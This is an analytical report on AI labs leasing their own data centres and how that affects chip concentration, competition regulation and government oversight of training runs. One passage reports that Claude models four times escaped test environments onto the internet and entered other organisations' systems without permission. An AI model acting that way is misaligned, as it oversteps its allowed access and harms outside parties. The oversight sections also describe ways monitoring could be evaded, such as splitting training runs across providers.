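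Purchases by other companies could matter more. For most of 2025, the five hyperscalers provided roughly 60% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. In the quarter ending in January 2026, their share fell to slightly over 50%, and Nvidia said its other customers had led the growth. This is only one quarter of data, but it suggests that the hyperscalers' share of ownership may have stopped rising.

### Who uses them

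Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) has the newest estimates of use, but they cover the end of 2025, before most of the direct leases.

| Developer | Capacity, million H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
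| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The figure for OpenAI is fairly solid, because the company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts and mostly used Nvidia chips. The figure for Anthropic is less reliable, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have paid less for its chips, or added most of them late in the year. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because neither company says how much of its computing goes to its AI lab. Google has said that about half goes to its cloud business, but that half includes running DeepMind's models for business customers.

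OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together had about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world total is difficult to calculate because some of the 20 million that chip makers had sold were still in transit or waiting to be installed. The next table shows how this delay affects the share.

| Average delay between sale and use | World capacity running, million | OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI | All five developers |
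|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 18% | 31% |
| Three months | 16 | 22% | 38% |
| Six months | 12 | 30% | 51% |

The three companies therefore used roughly 20–30% of what was running. The 51% for all five is probably too high, because a longer delay would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta. Nobody has good data on the delay. CoreWeave took about three months to install chips in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year. Many of Nvidia's new racks stood idle for months in early 2025 because they overheated.

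OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of computing power clearly grew during 2025, though its exact size is less certain. At the end of 2024, they had the use of about 0.6 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of all those sold by then. A year later they had 2.9 million, or 15%. They were renting nearly all of it from cloud companies, so use was becoming more concentrated before the labs began leasing on a large scale.

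### Who can cut off access

Nobody publishes a measure of who controls the chips, meaning who can decide what runs on them or cut off access. That control depends on contracts and on who has physical access to the machines. The table shows that a lab can have very different amounts of control under different arrangements, even when it is the main user in each.

| Chips | Owner | Main user | Who else could stop or limit the use |
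|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | Oracle, which runs the computers |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | SpaceX, which leases some of its equipment | Anthropic | SpaceX, on 90 days' notice once the initial period ends |
| Machines in Amazon's cloud that run Claude for Amazon's customers | Amazon | Those customers | Amazon, which operates the service |
| TPUs leased through AI XPV Platform | The SPV | Anthropic | Broadcom, if Anthropic defaults |

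Epoch AI counts the machines in the third row as Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for them. But Anthropic may not be able to move them to research to train a new model. Epoch AI leaves out the machines Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, because OpenAI didn't pay for those. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%.

Anthropic has more control over the leased TPUs. As long as it pays the rent, it decides how they are used, and neither Google nor Amazon can give them to another customer. This control is the main thing Anthropic gains from leasing, but Epoch AI's figures do not reflect it, because they would show about the same capacity if Anthropic rented those TPUs from Google's cloud.

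### A market of 100 chips

A small invented market shows why ownership and use of chips can move in opposite directions. At first, the hyperscalers own 70 of its 100 chips. Two large labs use 20, all rented from the hyperscalers. Chip makers then produce 20 more, and the table shows how the result depends on who gets them.

| The 20 new chips | Hyperscalers own | Large labs use |
|---|---|---|
| Before they arrive | 70% | 20% |
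| Investors buy them and lease them to a large lab | 58% | 33% |
| A hyperscaler buys them and rents them to the same lab | 75% | 33% |
| A neocloud buys them and rents them to small developers | 58% | 17% |

The direct lease reduces the hyperscalers' share of ownership by 12 percentage points and raises the large labs' share of use by 13. But the labs' share of use rises just as much when a hyperscaler buys the chips and rents them to the same lab. Direct leasing makes use more concentrated only if the lab gets chips it could not have rented.

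Anthropic probably did get some chips that way, because it was short of capacity throughout 2026 and the cloud companies couldn't supply all it wanted. Some of those chips would otherwise have gone to other buyers. In the example, everyone else still has 80 chips after the direct lease, but their share has fallen from 80% to 67%.

### Less power for the cloud companies

Direct leasing gives Amazon, Google and Microsoft less control over the labs. The FTC's January 2025 staff report on their partnerships, based on internal documents, found that one agreement in effect prevented a lab from releasing a new model before it was available on its partner's cloud. The report also found that a cloud company could see weekly revenue trends for its partner's models, and that one described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting what AI companies would need. A lab that plans its own sites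 can keep more of this information private.

The FTC staff also described how hard it is to switch cloud providers. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Labs that used Google's or Amazon's own chips were even more tied to one supplier, because each company offered its chips only through its own cloud. Google's chips, called TPUs, are now available outside its cloud, so Anthropic could leave Google's cloud without rewriting all its software.

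More companies are also selling computing power. Reflection AI, a start-up, pays $150 million a month to rent a large amount of capacity from SpaceX, which was not in the market a year earlier. SpaceX also rents to Google and Anthropic.

But more landlords do not necessarily mean more choice for every tenant. Anthropic benefits because Hut 8 and TeraWulf now compete with Amazon to house its machines. Small developers cannot use those buildings during Anthropic's leases, which last 15 or 20 years. Customers other than the large labs benefit only if the new landlords also build for them, or if the labs' move frees cloud capacity. Anthropic's cloud contracts are still growing, so its move has not freed much capacity yet.

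### Can the largest labs outbid everyone else?

Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in August 2026 that control of computing power was becoming more concentrated. He said computing power typically cost $10–15 million per megawatt-year. At that price, a small company could rent an Nvidia rack, download a free model such as Kimi and make a profit by selling access to it. But OpenAI and Anthropic were earning $30–40 million from each megawatt, so they could pay prices at which the small company would lose money.

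By Patel's figures, the two labs are taking about 30% of the capacity added worldwide in 2026. If they kept growing at their recent pace, they would take 70–80% of the capacity added in 2028 and end that year with about 100 of the world's roughly 200 gigawatts. He thought they would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt-year to get that much.

Epoch AI reaches a similar result. If two labs use 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples, their combined share grows by a third each year. It doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. This is an illustration, not a forecast. As the labs run out of other companies' capacity to take over, they can grow only as fast as the industry adds capacity.

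Patel called 100 gigawatts "a very aggressive goal". Higher interest rates and local bans on data centres could slow construction. He also thought the labs would have less money to bid with if safety concerns kept them from releasing their best models. That last obstacle eased somewhat when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

The way lenders finance data centres also favours large labs. Patel pointed out that most data centre developers have to sign up a customer before they can borrow, so the capacity goes to whoever can make a large commitment years ahead. Anthropic made $517 billion of such deals in 11 months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. A university that wants 500 chips for three months can't offer a lender anything comparable. Broadcom and Google wouldn't have much reason to guarantee its payments either,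 because it would never order enough chips to justify the risk.

SpaceX and Meta are exceptions, because they can afford to build before they have a customer. This could help smaller users if they end up with machines that no large lab wants. During a shortage, though, the two companies can wait for the highest bidder.

### Smaller developers and universities

The best evidence that large customers were crowding out small ones comes from 2023. In documents the FTC staff obtained, one cloud company wrote that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" (GPUs are the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes). It added that steep discounts were encouraging those customers to hoard chips. A cloud company also wrote that it was turning away start-ups that needed many chips for a short time but couldn't sign long contracts. The FTC staff did not know whether this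 had improved since.

The hourly price of an H100 chip on a one-year rental fell from about $3 in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. It then rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. A research group with a fixed budget would get 23% fewer chip-hours after such a rise.

Large blocks of computing power have become much more expensive. Google's contract with SpaceX covers 110,000 chips, or around 280,000 H100-equivalents, for $920 million a month. It runs for almost three years and works out at about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. In August 2025, three-year contracts typically cost $1.30–1.60. Google can afford to pay about three times the 2025 price, but few start-ups could.

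Evidence about universities is thinner. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often open AI research papers mention particular chips. It projects about 49,000 mentions in 2026, 10.7% more than in 2025 and just above the 2024 peak, so researchers evidently haven't lost access altogether. But the index counts a paper that used eight chips for a day the same as one that used a thousand for a month, so it could miss academics falling far behind the labs. The world's stock of computing power tripled in 2025, while mentions dipped.

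Developers with much less computing power can still make competitive models, for now. Patel estimates that the leading Chinese labs, apart from ByteDance, have at most 100–200 megawatts each, while Anthropic will have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Yet the best freely downloadable models, many of them Chinese, are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that this gap has widened slightly since October 2025. Continued widening would be better evidence that concentrated computing power is shutting out competitors than any figure for who owns or uses the chips.

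### What competition authorities are looking at

The FTC staff report is the most detailed official study of the labs' ties to their suppliers, but it covers only three partnerships, up to the beginning of 2025, and does not find that anyone broke the law. Its main concern about computing power is that a cloud company that owns part of a lab may have a reason to limit the capacity it sells to the lab's competitors, because it profits when the lab succeeds. The staff produced the report under the Biden administration, and Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) considered its significance under President Trump uncertain.

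The same reasoning applies to chip makers that guarantee a lab's payments. Once the first half of OpenAI's Ohio campus is open, Nvidia could owe up to $105 billion if OpenAI defaults. If a late delivery of chips made a default one percentage point more likely, Nvidia's expected loss would rise by up to about $1 billion. Nvidia would then have a reason to supply OpenAI before a smaller customer willing to pay the same price. Lawyers raised a similar worry in 2025, when Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia replied that its investments would not affect how it treated other customers, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's $100 billion investment in OpenAI raises big antitrust concerns*.

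The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia since 2024. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) describes the department's inquiry into whether Nvidia penalised buyers who also used other companies' chips. In October 2026, NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reported that officials were asking about Nvidia's investments, acquisitions and sales practices, and whether it had pressured customers. They were also examining its $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

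The department has also sent Nvidia a formal demand for information about a licensing deal with Groq, a smaller chip designer whose chief executive joined Nvidia. The department could fine Nvidia but probably wouldn't undo the deal, according to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq*. Neither report mentions guarantees, but Nvidia gave its guarantee in Ohio in exchange for exclusive supply, so questions about its sales practices could well extend to that guarantee.

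Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has concentrated on cloud companies. Its *Cloud services market investigation*, which ended in July 2025, recommended considering whether to give Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the regulator impose binding rules on them. City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful” cloud dominance* reported that the CMA thought AI had only slightly affected competition between cloud companies so far, but expected the effect to grow because of those companies' close ties with model developers.

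In March 2026 the CMA nevertheless decided not to pursue those cloud investigations for the time being, according to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. It instead opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software. The CMA said Amazon and Microsoft had taken steps to make it easier to use several clouds together and to address the fees for moving data out of them. In October the CMA (2026) proposed giving Microsoft the special status for its business software and concluded that more could be done to improve choice in cloud services. Its final decision on Microsoft is due by February 2027.

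Cheaper data transfers would help a British company move its files from Amazon to Microsoft, but they would do little for a start-up that can't find chips because larger customers have reserved them for years to come. To help that start-up, a regulator would have to examine the reservations and whether suppliers give priority to labs they invest in or whose payments they guarantee. Such favouritism would be hard to prove during a shortage, because a supplier can always say that the largest labs ordered earlier and paid more.

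## What does the shift change for government oversight?

Competition authorities worry about the power that cloud companies have over AI labs, but researchers in AI governance have seen a use for it. If a lab can train a large model only on a cloud company's machines, a government can require that company to report the training run or stop it. This doesn't work when a lab leases its own building and chips, because no cloud company is involved. So far, the US government has lost only a possible safeguard, because no US rule ever required cloud companies to report or stop American labs' training runs.

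### The cloud company as a checkpoint

Two papers from early 2024 developed the idea. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why computing power is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data, algorithms or trained models and send them abroad, but chips are physical objects, and only a few companies make the best ones. Thousands of chips in one place are hard to hide, governments can keep chips from particular buyers, and engineers can measure how much work they do. The paper's 19 authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, disagreed about which of the resulting policies were desirable.

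*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a role for cloud companies like that of banks in stopping money laundering. Banks must identify their customers, keep records, investigate suspicious payments and sometimes freeze accounts. Cloud companies could do the same for very large users of AI chips, and could also protect those users' models from theft. They already have much of the information they would need from billing. The number of chips a customer rents, multiplied by the rental time, sets an upper limit on the size of any model the customer could have trained.

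President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify their foreign customers and take on further monitoring and reporting duties (Akin Gump, *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*). President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The cloud proposal did not automatically lapse, because it rested partly on an older order, but it seems not to have advanced. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as not enacted in March 2025 (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*). *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 article by VOVE ID, a firm that sells identity checks, treats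 the final rule as still to come.

The rule would have covered only foreign customers, so even if it had taken effect, OpenAI and Anthropic could have ignored it wherever they trained their models. California came closer to creating a check on American labs. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who could train very large models, and to keep the ability to shut down those customers' computing. The governor vetoed it, and the law California passed a year later left those duties out.

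Foreign customers are still the best argument for a checkpoint. US export rules restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company can generally rent the same chips in a third country. The Commerce Department does not interpret its powers as covering cloud services, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the think tank IAPS. The brief cites reports that Chinese companies may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would raise China's supply of advanced computing by about 60%. A bill to extend the department's powers to cloud services passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 and was still awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

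American labs' leases in Texas or Louisiana don't affect government oversight, but ownership of data centres abroad does. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Veld and Baker, 2025) examined 775 data centres outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. The US government can put pressure on those operators even after the chips have left the country. It lacks that leverage over Mistral's site near Paris, where a French company owns the chips.

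### Four jobs in a leased building

Of the tasks involved in oversight, identifying users is the one the shift harms least. Anyone can find out that Anthropic trains large models without asking a cloud company, and investors who lend billions against a lab's rent look into the tenant more closely than any cloud company would. Identification becomes harder when a lab sublets. If Anthropic rented spare machines to a start-up, as SpaceX has rented machines to Anthropic, only Anthropic would know who was using them. A customer-identification rule would therefore have to cover labs as well as cloud companies.

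Reporting gets harder because the lab now keeps the detailed usage records. The chip maker still knows how many racks it delivered, the company that owns them knows where they are, and the landlord knows how much electricity the building draws. Together, these companies could report the largest model the site could have trained since it opened, but not whether the lab trained it.

A lab that moves out of the cloud escapes only a fairly crude check, because cloud companies can verify less than people tend to expect. Heim and colleagues thought a provider could probably tell large-scale training from serving customers by looking at how heavily the chips were used and how they communicated. But without seeing the lab's code, the provider could not tell what data had gone into a model or whether the lab had run a particular safety test.

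Confidential computing might allow more detailed checks. It lets a chip certify a fact about the work it has done, such as the result of a safety test, without revealing the code or the data. Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully proved these methods in commercial use. If they do work, the checks will not depend on who owns the data centre, and the chip maker will become more important than the cloud company.

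Independence matters as much as access. Heim and colleagues warned that a cloud company with close ties to a lab has a strong reason to help the lab report falsely, since both profit from fast progress. For such cases they suggested extra outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers, and they insisted that a company should not escape the rules by calling its own use of chips "internal". Amazon and Google each own part of Anthropic. Hut 8 is not known to own any of it, but it expects 15 years of rent from River Bend and would be reluctant to report the company that pays it.

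Enforcement is the hardest task to transfer to other companies. A cloud company can use software to lock out one customer without disrupting the others. The table lists what the companies involved in a directly leased site could do instead. The entries are inferences from those companies' usual roles, and a particular contract may give them more or less power.

| Company | What it can see | What it could stop | Why it might not |
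|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Electricity use, who enters | The power supply | Cutting it also stops services for the lab's customers, and the landlord needs the rent |
| Site operator | Faults, repairs, perhaps network traffic | Individual machines | It works for the lab |
| Chip maker | Chips delivered | New chips, repairs, software updates | This takes months to hurt, and it wants the next order |
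| Chip owner and its lenders | Where the racks are, whether the rent arrives | Later purchases; they can take the racks after a default | They have no grounds while the lab pays |
| The lab | The training run itself | The training run itself | It would be policing itself |

Lenders would have more power if the lease treated a serious breach of AI law as a default. They might resist such a clause, because it would let a regulator's decision put their money at risk.

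Sastry and colleagues listed more ambitious ideas, including a registry of AI chips, chips that someone could disable remotely, and chips that would run a very large training job only after several parties had approved it. All of these apply to the chip itself, whichever building it is in. The last two would need new hardware and considerable research, and a remote off switch would be an obvious target for hackers.

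### A training run at River Bend

Suppose that in 2028 Anthropic uses the whole River Bend campus in Louisiana to train one model. If the site gets as much computing capacity per megawatt as Epoch AI reports for Google's chips at Lake Mariner, its 245 megawatts would power about 340,000 H100-equivalents. Heim and colleagues calculated that about 60,000 H100s would need 90 days to reach 10^26 operations. River Bend would reach that total in about 16 days.

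A cloud provider could see from its own records that one customer had enough chips for such a run. It could ask the customer to declare what it was doing and check the answer against how the machines behaved. Under the scheme Heim and colleagues proposed, the provider could also refuse access until the customer proved that it had notified the government.

At River Bend, Hut 8 would see power use rise and stay high. It might recognise the power fluctuations typical of training, but batteries can smooth those out, and Hut 8 could not tell from electricity readings whether Anthropic was training one very large model or ten smaller ones. The investors who own the chips would know even less, and only Anthropic could say what it was training.

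Oversight through cloud providers has a weakness too. Anthropic already rents from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, and each of them sees only its own share of the work. Heim and colleagues worried that a developer could stay under a reporting threshold by splitting a run between providers, much as criminals split bank deposits. They suggested that providers could share information to catch this. A lab with a dozen sites of its own and four big cloud contracts would be harder to monitor, but oversight through cloud providers would have had gaps in 2026 even if no developer had leased its own data centre.

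Suppose a regulator with the legal power to order Anthropic to stop does so on the tenth day, and Anthropic refuses. At an Amazon data centre, the regulator could turn to Amazon. At River Bend, it would have to go to court, and eventually someone might have to cut the power. A large listed company is unlikely to let things go that far. Under-reporting is a more realistic danger, and for detecting it, losing a cloud provider's separate records matters more than losing the provider's ability to shut down the computers.

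An outside cloud company might also notice an accident that the lab had missed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Cloud companies meter the data that leaves their clusters, so they have a chance of spotting unusual traffic. A lab with its own data centre has to monitor this traffic itself or pay someone else to do it.

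### What outsiders can see

Leased sites are in some ways easier to watch than rented cloud capacity, because someone has to apply for permits, sign a power contract and put up large buildings, often where they stand out. Permits revealed the gas engines at OpenAI's Shackelford County campus, and satellite images let outsiders follow the construction at Abilene.

Securities filings also disclose what some deals are worth and who the suppliers are. Anthropic's two largest cloud deals, with Google and Amazon, appear in those companies' filings only as part of much bigger totals, as capefearadvisors points out. Smaller suppliers report their Anthropic contracts individually. TeraWulf, for example, is small enough that it has to tell shareholders about its Kentucky lease. When Anthropic moves a gigawatt of work from Google's cloud to former bitcoin miners, the public probably learns more about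 where the machines are and what they cost.

None of these methods reveals what the machines are doing, and they work better for giant campuses than for the smaller sites Anthropic has been leasing. At the River Bend ratio, even an 80-megawatt site would reach 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. If the chips went into an existing data centre, satellite images might show nothing new.

Biden's order would have helped with oversight, because it required companies to report the existence and location of very large clusters. It applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed one, so a lease would not have exempted either the lab or the company that owned the chips. Heim and colleagues noted at the time that the reporting threshold was too high to catch every cluster that could train a leading model.

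### Rules that follow the developer

The main current and forthcoming laws apply to whoever develops the model, whether the lab owns, leases or rents its chips.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties apply when the developer offers the model in the EU, even if it trained the model in Louisiana, where a training run using the full River Bend site would pass the threshold in less than two days.

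California's 2025 law applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, with stricter duties for those that have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and tell the state about critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, is similar and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. These obligations do not depend on who owns the data centre, so they are the same for OpenAI in Oracle's cloud and Anthropic in Hut 8's building.

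The White House accord of September 2026 also places its duties on the developer. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models during training and use, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to bring in an outside auditor, and to have a board committee oversee it all. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and the neoclouds did not sign. An auditor could do some of the checking a cloud company might have done, for example by comparing a lab's account of its training runs with its chip and electricity records. But the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each auditor may look at different things.

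The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves. The accord now has deadlines, however. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that the six companies would hire their auditors by the end of the month and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January, Reuters reported.

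The government has also sought early access to the models themselves. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to let it use advanced models for 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). The framework behind the order is confidential. In September a group of organisations asked the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Until he does, outsiders cannot tell whether the government uses it to ask labs about their data centres.

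The clearest evidence that the US government can restrict a lab without a cloud company's help also comes from June 2026. The Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed an export licence to transfer two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Anthropic switched off access to both until 1 July, according to a Lawfare article of October 2026. It would presumably have had to do the same if it had owned every chip involved. But the department relied on rules about military and intelligence users, and IAPS doubts that the department's powers clearly cover people who use a model over the internet without receiving a copy.

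All these rules depend heavily on what the lab reports about itself. Heim and colleagues criticised Biden's order for the same reason, because it called for developers to report test results and computing totals but gave nobody the job of checking them. A regulator that wanted a second source today could ask chip makers for delivery records and utilities for meter readings, which would exist whether the lab rented or leased.

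Freely downloadable models limit this approach, largely regardless of who holds the lease. *Beyond Training (2026)*, a paper on the oversight of models in use, argues that cloud companies could in principle keep records of large-scale use as well as of training. It also relays the counter-argument that good downloadable models make a cloud checkpoint partly obsolete, because people can run them almost anywhere. A rule about River Bend, for example, would not stop someone from running a downloaded model on a rented rack in another country.

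### Who guards the building?

According to Heim and colleagues, the provider in an ordinary cloud contract manages the locks, guards and cameras, updates the machines' built-in software, controls which staff can touch the machines, disposes safely of old hardware and protects the network. The customer protects its own data and decides which of its employees can access it. A large cloud company spreads its security costs over thousands of customers.

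A direct lease splits the provider's half of the work. The landlord would normally guard the fence and the power equipment, an operator such as Fluidstack would install and repair the machines, and the lab would have to secure the network and everything on it. One company may then employ the technician who replaces a faulty machine, a second may control the gate, and a third may own the machine. If a model's weights leaked, each could blame the others, so the contracts need to specify who checks the staff and who keeps the entry records.

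Anthropic is leasing from several developers, which adds to the risk because someone who wants to steal Claude needs to get into only one site that holds a copy. Former bitcoin miners know how to protect a warehouse full of expensive machines, but they may not be able to protect the weights from a foreign intelligence service. Cloud companies may not be able to either. Heim and colleagues thought cloud companies' usual measures were probably enough against opportunistic attackers but not against skilled and patient ones.

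The end of a lease needs planning too. If Anthropic defaulted and Broadcom had the racks sold, someone would first have to make sure that no copy of the weights remained in storage. Cloud companies do this routinely with their own machines, but creditors in a hurry to sell might skip it.

Not having to share a building with strangers may make up for the extra landlords, but only if the lab spends enough on security.

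The law leaves most data-centre security to the companies. The EU's AI Act makes the developer of a systemic-risk model responsible for protecting the model's physical infrastructure, which presumably includes data centres the developer doesn't own. California asks large developers to describe how they secure the weights of unreleased models. The 2025 US AI Action Plan called for data centres that could resist the most capable foreign states, but for military and intelligence use, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. A June 2026 draft bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), has a section on model-weight and data-centre security, but the section's heading mentions only a report.

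American law already requires data centres that store health records or defence data to take particular precautions, and Heim and colleagues suggested treating AI models the same way. Such a rule could apply to the building itself, so it would cover Amazon, Hut 8 and SB Energy alike.

### A federal landlord in Ohio

The Department of Energy controls part of the land at PORTS-Pike, which gives the government leverage it lacks at most sites. As a landowner, the department could in principle make its consent conditional on security standards or inspections that no general law requires.

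OpenAI's published commitments for the site don't cover what the machines are training. OpenAI says that SB Energy will pay the full cost of the grid upgrades and transmission lines, and that the cooling system will recirculate its water. It has also promised $40 million for local priorities, in addition to $40 million from SB Energy, and a yearly public report on hiring, community investment, water and energy. The department may have agreed other terms privately, but it is an awkward choice of inspector because it wants the campus built and has been promoting the site to developers.

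### Who pays for the wires?

Regulators have acted much faster on electricity than on training runs, probably because voters see their electricity bills. In early March 2026, seven companies, including OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House pledge to supply their own power for AI data centres (Smith, *Top tech companies sign Trump's pledge to provide their own power*). Trump had announced the pledge in his State of the Union address the week before. It is not binding (BingX, *US Tech Giants Sign White House "Ratepayer Protection" Pledge*). Anthropic was not among the seven, but it had made its own promise on grid costs in February.

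A data centre can raise its neighbours' electricity bills even if it pays for all its own grid connections. Suppose a campus uses so much power that the wholesale price rises by $5 per megawatt-hour. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year then pays up to $50 more, with no explanation on its bill. A Cornell University study of four large American grids found effects of this kind, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*. Wholesale prices rose most where the grid was already stretched, and in 2025 the burden was greatest for poorer rural households. New power plants can prevent these price rises if they open as soon as the data centre does.

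If a data centre's tenant leaves early, the utility's other customers may have to pay for equipment bought to serve it, unless somebody has guaranteed the money. A utility that spends $1 billion on equipment for a campus and plans to recover it evenly over 20 years still has about $750 million to recover after five. Amazon could easily cover that sum, but a small developer whose only tenant had just failed probably could not. This may be why Anthropic has guaranteed part of one data-centre company's electricity contract.

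On 18 June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees transmission between states, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules on connections and costs for very large users. The Department of Energy (2026) welcomed the orders the same day. The department had started the process in October 2025 by asking for standard connection rules for users of 20 megawatts or more, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. That threshold would cover even the smallest sites that Anthropic has considered.

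Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026) lists two of the concerns in FERC's order to PJM, the operator whose region includes the Ohio campus. FERC was concerned that PJM's rules don't deal properly with how large users apply and operate, and that they do too little to stop costs from shifting to other customers. The grid operators had 60 days to respond about their rules and 30 days to report on whether they would have enough generation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*.

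FERC chose separate proceedings for six regions over one national rule, as Gulstone, Forshay and colleagues (2026) explain in a note for the law firm Holland & Knight. The results may differ by region, and the six regions exclude some of the labs' biggest sites. The area around Abilene and Milam County is on the separate grid that covers most of Texas, and Georgia Power does not belong to any of the six regions.

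Better rules for connecting to the grid would also help anyone trying to keep track of AI. A grid operator that studies every request above 20 megawatts has something close to a register of large new data centres, including those that labs never announce. However, the register would name whoever requested the power, which is often the data centre's landlord rather than the AI developer using it.

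### Local consent

Towns and counties cannot regulate how a lab trains its models, but they can often refuse it permission to build a data centre. At least 50 local ballot measures in 13 states dealt with data centres in 2026. Voters had decided 47 of them by 4 November, and 46 of the results favoured tighter controls, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). People usually organise such votes where a project has already caused a dispute, so these results overstate national opposition. But a CBS News exit poll also found that large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats opposed a data centre in their own community.

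Many councils have stopped accepting data centre applications while they write new rules. When Mooresville in North Carolina adopted a 12-month pause in November, 56 other municipalities in the state already had one, as WFAE's *Mooresville approves 12-month moratorium on new data center projects* (2026) reported. Edmond in Oklahoma has extended its pause to June 2027. Memphis, where xAI built Colossus, also has a pause and is working on permanent rules for large data centres. In Aurora, Colorado, a developer abandoned a project on the night the council voted for a partial moratorium, according to CBS News' *Aurora passes partial data center moratorium*.

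These decisions are partly about AI itself. People who have no say in whether OpenAI trains a larger model can still vote on a substation for a data centre. In the exit poll, most voters expected AI to do more harm than good, and they opposed having a data centre nearby. Those who expected AI to help were more open to one.

Direct leasing brings the labs into more of these disputes. A lab that rents computing capacity from Amazon leaves the zoning hearings to Amazon, but one that leases a dozen sites itself needs local consent for each. It usually seeks that consent through a developer whom residents may never have heard of, and it may not be present when the developer makes promises on its behalf. OpenAI has tried to address this in Ohio by negotiating a public compact with the community.

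A moratorium on new projects usually doesn't apply to existing buildings, so it makes sites that already have permits and power more valuable. Companies such as TeraWulf and Hut 8 could then charge the labs more. Anthropic could also put more of its chips into existing data centres, where there may be no public hearing.
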